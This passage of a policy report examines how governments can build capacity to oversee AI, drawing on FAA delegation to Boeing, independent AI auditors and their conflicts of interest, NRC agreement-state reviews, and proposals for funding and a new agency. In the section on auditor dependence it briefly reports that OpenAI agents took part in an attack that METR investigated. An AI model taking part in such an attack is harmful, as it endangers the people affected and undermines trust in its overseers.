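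Delegation also puts the employees in a difficult position. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members adequately independent. Gates describes documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than a violation would have been, because stricter enforcement of the same process would not have caught the problem.

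### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that allows the FAA to impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on employees doing the agency's work, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing paid $1.21 million, a small sum for an airliner manufacturer, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. The law also required an expert panel to review delegation. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

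By June 2026, the FAA had not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021. One was to update the rule for modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. This is probably the reform most relevant to MCAS, which Boeing added to a design that the FAA first certified in 1967.

In 2019 the FAA took back another delegated task for the 737 MAX, the final check that each finished plane is fit to fly. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel flew off a 737 MAX in mid-air. That October, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General judged the FAA's oversight processes "not effective" in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

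The FAA returned the final checks to Boeing gradually. From September 2025, the two took weekly turns. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar, so the FAA let Boeing do all the checks from July 2026.

This trial was sensible because it compared the company's judgement with the regulator's before the regulator gave up the work. But the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 47 planes a month, so each side could have checked only about 235 in ten months. The comparison could show that Boeing's inspectors were generally lax, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs in one plane in 1,000. More importantly, a final check tests whether a plane matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of the approved design. The trial is therefore little evidence of whether Boeing's employees can judge new software. In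 November 2026 the inspector general began another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

Regulators might delegate checks to an AI developer's engineers because they know its model better than anyone else. Officials would still need enough expertise to decide what to delegate and to repeat some of the checks themselves. Delegation could therefore help a competent regulator with too few staff, but it would be dangerous for a body like the Texas motor vehicle department, which has no engineers to supervise the company's employees.

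### Independent verifiers

An independent verifier is a private or non-profit body outside the developer that tests or audits a system for a regulator or under a law. New York City relies on such auditors to measure bias in hiring software. Several governments now want verifiers for the most capable AI models.

In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires major developers of these models to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California followed in September with two laws on auditors. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify verification organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered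 auditors may not do the audits that AB 1405 covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

A covered audit in California is an assessment of the "internal controls, processes or systems" needed to comply with state law. A check that the company followed its own procedures might satisfy this definition, even if nobody tested the model. Such a check has some value, but Uber could have followed all its procedures in Tempe and still had software that did not account for jaywalkers.

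The Great American AI Act, the federal draft under which the AI testing centre would license verifiers, goes further by having them watch the most capable models continuously for catastrophic risks. Fathom, a group that campaigns for such verifiers, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a verifier would notify the US attorney general, and those of participating states, if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The attorneys general could then ask a court for an order or penalties. A developer that ignored its verifier's advice would therefore risk a lawsuit if the system did not comply. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the centre would decide how much risk is acceptable, in consultation with other agencies and outside experts.

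Verifiers would supply expertise and staff, and prosecutors would supply legal power, which is a good division of labour. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also create licensed verifiers, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who pays the verifier, and who chooses it

The main problem with verifiers is that they depend on the companies they examine. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years. A harsh report that ended the contract would cost the auditor $2 million. It could protect that income without lying, by choosing a milder word or leaving a doubtful test out of the summary.

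Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator behind the auditor register, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (CalMatters, in Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Her remark is second-hand, but it describes an obvious incentive. It also shows that access matters as much as money, since a verifier cannot test an unreleased model if the developer shuts it out, however much funding it has.

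Even an investigator that wants to be independent may need help from the company it is investigating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack involving OpenAI's agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. It did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Neither fact makes METR's findings wrong, but few non-profits could have paid for that much computing, so OpenAI's cooperation probably determined how thorough the inquiry could be.

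*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The auditor in the example above would then lose nothing by writing a harsh report, because the developer would not choose the next auditor. An industry fee would pay for the audits, but developers would opt in. A developer with something to hide might stay out, so the clearinghouse would work much better if a law made participation compulsory. Tech Policy Press has published a related proposal for a shared fund that would pay only assessors who have a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems and good security of their own.

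Another proposal is to require developers to buy liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would assess risks carefully because their own capital would be at stake. This argument is persuasive for frequent harms with a clear price, such as minor robotaxi collisions. It is weaker for rare disasters, because insurers have no history of claims to learn from, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay. Insurers also have little reason to care about harm that nobody can trace to a developer.

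### Who checks the verifier

Licensing moves the need for technical competence to whoever issues the licences. The federal centre could recognise a poor test of a model because its own staff run such tests. California gave the job to an agency that mostly oversees the state's administrative departments. The agency can easily check whether an auditor has paid a fee or owns shares in a client, but it will need specialists to judge whether the auditor's tests are good. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

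An earlier version of AB 1405 would have let people report auditors to a state agency. The agency would have kept the reports while the auditor was registered and for ten years afterwards, according to a 2025 analysis from the California State Senate. These reports could expose conflicts of interest, but few outsiders would know that an auditor had missed a dangerous ability in a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on what counts as an adequate audit and whether to place evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Banks and nuclear plants already have resident inspectors. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers could see a problem months before an auditor who comes once a year. But the evaluator might also find it harder to criticise people after sharing an office with them for a year, and regular rotation is a simple precaution against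 this.

Verifiers also have to find qualified people. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a US government report from NTIA, relayed comments that there were too few people to evaluate AI systems and that auditors could come to serve the interests of those who hired them. Private firms can pay more than state agencies, so private verification may well attract more engineers, but it could also draw them away from the public bodies that are supposed to check the verifiers.

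### Nuclear agreement states

American nuclear law requires a state to prove its competence before it receives regulatory authority. Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor to let states, by agreement, regulate most radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and research. The NRC still regulates nuclear reactors. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, and about 40 states now have one.

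To obtain an agreement, a governor certifies that the state has an adequate programme and wants the responsibility. The NRC independently examines the state's laws, licensing procedures, inspection plans and preparations for accidents, and considers whether the state has enough trained people for the licences it would take over. It may sign only if it finds that the programme can protect public health and safety and is compatible with the NRC's own.

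The NRC then reviews each state every four or five years. The review team includes officials from other agreement states, which spreads the work and lets those officials bring useful ideas back to their own programs. The team looks at staffing and training, overdue inspections, the quality of licensing, and how the state handles incidents and complaints. They read case files and accompany inspectors on visits to the hospitals and companies that use the materials. This makes the review far more informative than the surveys in which British regulators and US transport staff rated themselves.

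A panel of senior NRC managers decides whether a state's programme is adequate. If the programme has weaknesses, the NRC can monitor it more closely, require an improvement plan or put it on probation, as it did with Georgia's in 2013. The NRC can also suspend or end its agreement with the state and take the work back. Idaho gave up its programme in 1991.

The arrangement tests a state's expertise and staffing but does not pay for them. A state can pass a review and lose its two best inspectors the following month. The heaviest sanction is difficult to use because the NRC would suddenly need staff to handle hundreds of the state's licences. The most likely failure is therefore a programme that stays mediocre for years under closer monitoring.

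### A competence test for AI supervisors

Nuclear reviewers can rely on agreed limits for radiation doses, but there is no equivalent number for how safe a driverless lorry or a prescribing chatbot must be. A similar review for AI could still test officials' competence without settling that question first.

Examiners could test a state's reviewers by giving them ten safety cases, five of them sound and five containing a total of 20 planted flaws. The flaws might include a simulation that leaves out night-time pedestrians or a test driver whom nobody monitors. The reviewers would have to find the flaws without rejecting the sound cases, since otherwise they could pass by objecting to everything. If they found 16 of the 20 flaws, their true detection rate could be between about 56 and 94 per cent, so the examiners would need to repeat the test with new cases every year or two.

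A second exercise could use the logs of a crash. Officials would receive only what a company had volunteered and have to work out what else to request. An official who had learned from the Cruise case would ask what the car did after it first stopped. A third exercise could measure how long the state took to halt a fleet after deciding to.

Finding an examiner is the harder problem. If a state fails the NRC's test, the NRC keeps responsibility for work it already does. If Texas failed a test for supervising driverless cars, NHTSA could not take over, because it issues no operating permits and has few specialists. Officials from states that had already passed could do much of the reviewing, as they do in the nuclear programme, but a federal or joint body would still have to supervise testing in the states that failed. For tests of frontier models, the federal testing centre already has suitable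 experts, but it cannot grant or withdraw a state's authority to supervise them.

The idea would also give Congress a third option on pre-emption. It could give responsibility for regulating driverless cars to the states that passed, instead of barring every state from regulating them or letting a state with no engineers approve them.

### Technologists in enforcement offices

A state attorney general usually has strong powers to demand evidence, but the lawyers in the office may not know what evidence exists. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving technical specialists from the first stage of a case through the design of the remedy. Its four authors all held senior technology posts at federal agencies.

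This approach mainly supplies expertise, which helps an office get better information. After a robotaxi crash, for example, a technologist would know to ask for the software version, the list of objects the car had detected and the commands it sent to the brakes. A company would find such a specific request harder to evade.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that offices without technologists borrow them from the state's digital service, universities or U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments for free. Staff exchanges and consulting agreements are further options. Borrowed experts suit a single investigation, but they may be unavailable on the day a fleet has to stop. An office probably also needs at least one technical employee to recognise when to call in outside experts, which New York City's consumer agency often failed to do.

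The paper gives no figures for costs or results. Data analysts at New York City's consumer agency helped win a wage deal with DoorDash, which suggests that a few people who can read a company's records may pay for themselves.

### Sharing experts and paying for them

Small states could share a technical team. If six specialists cost $300,000 each a year, including overheads, ten states could split the $1.8 million total for $180,000 each, less than the cost of employing one specialist alone. They would also have access to a wider range of skills and to cover when a specialist was ill. The EU appointed a larger pool of this kind, with 60 independent experts, in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

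A shared team works badly if every state needs help in the same week, for example after a fault appears in software that drives cars in all ten. The states would have to agree beforehand on who gets help first and on how the team may use one state's confidential evidence in another. Each state would keep its own legal powers, so a state that cannot suspend a fleet could not act on the team's advice to do so.

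Fees on developers could cover the cost. California estimated that evaluating driverless technology would take $475,000 a year in staff work. Split equally among the three companies with deployment permits in June 2026, that would be about $158,000 each. Spread over the 1,457 vehicles that Texas had authorised by the same month, it would be $326 per vehicle. A charge per vehicle would burden small developers less than an equal split, and would still be tiny compared with the price of a robotaxi.

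Fees can weaken the department's independence, however. If three companies paid equal shares, shutting one down would cost the department a third of its fee income. The state could avoid this by collecting the fees centrally and guaranteeing the department's budget for several years. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees, so a technical regulator can be funded this way.

Higher pay would make the posts easier to fill, though it would not give officials any new powers. Closing the gap of more than $300,000 between the federal pay limit and the median AI company engineer's earnings would cost at least $6.1 million a year for 20 specialists. That is more than half of the federal testing centre's annual allocation, but very little for the federal government. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pay more than ordinary agencies.

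### A new agency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 a body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the SEC. AI has no comparable body of federal law and no comparable agency. A FINRA for AI would therefore have industry's expertise but would mostly enforce industry-written standards. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

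Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. Only this arrangement could supply every part of capacity at once. It is also the slowest, because Congress has to pass the law and the agency then has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as everyone else. Its remit would be very wide, and an expert on frontier models may know nothing about heart drugs or hiring.

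Political independence would be the hardest part to secure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss commissioners. The Federation therefore argues for private auditors under a federal clearinghouse, but politicians could pressure the clearinghouse too.

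Congress could still protect a new agency by requiring it to publish its test results, funding it for several years at a time and letting states act on its findings if federal officials do not. A president might be able to replace the agency's head, but would find it harder to hide what its engineers had found.
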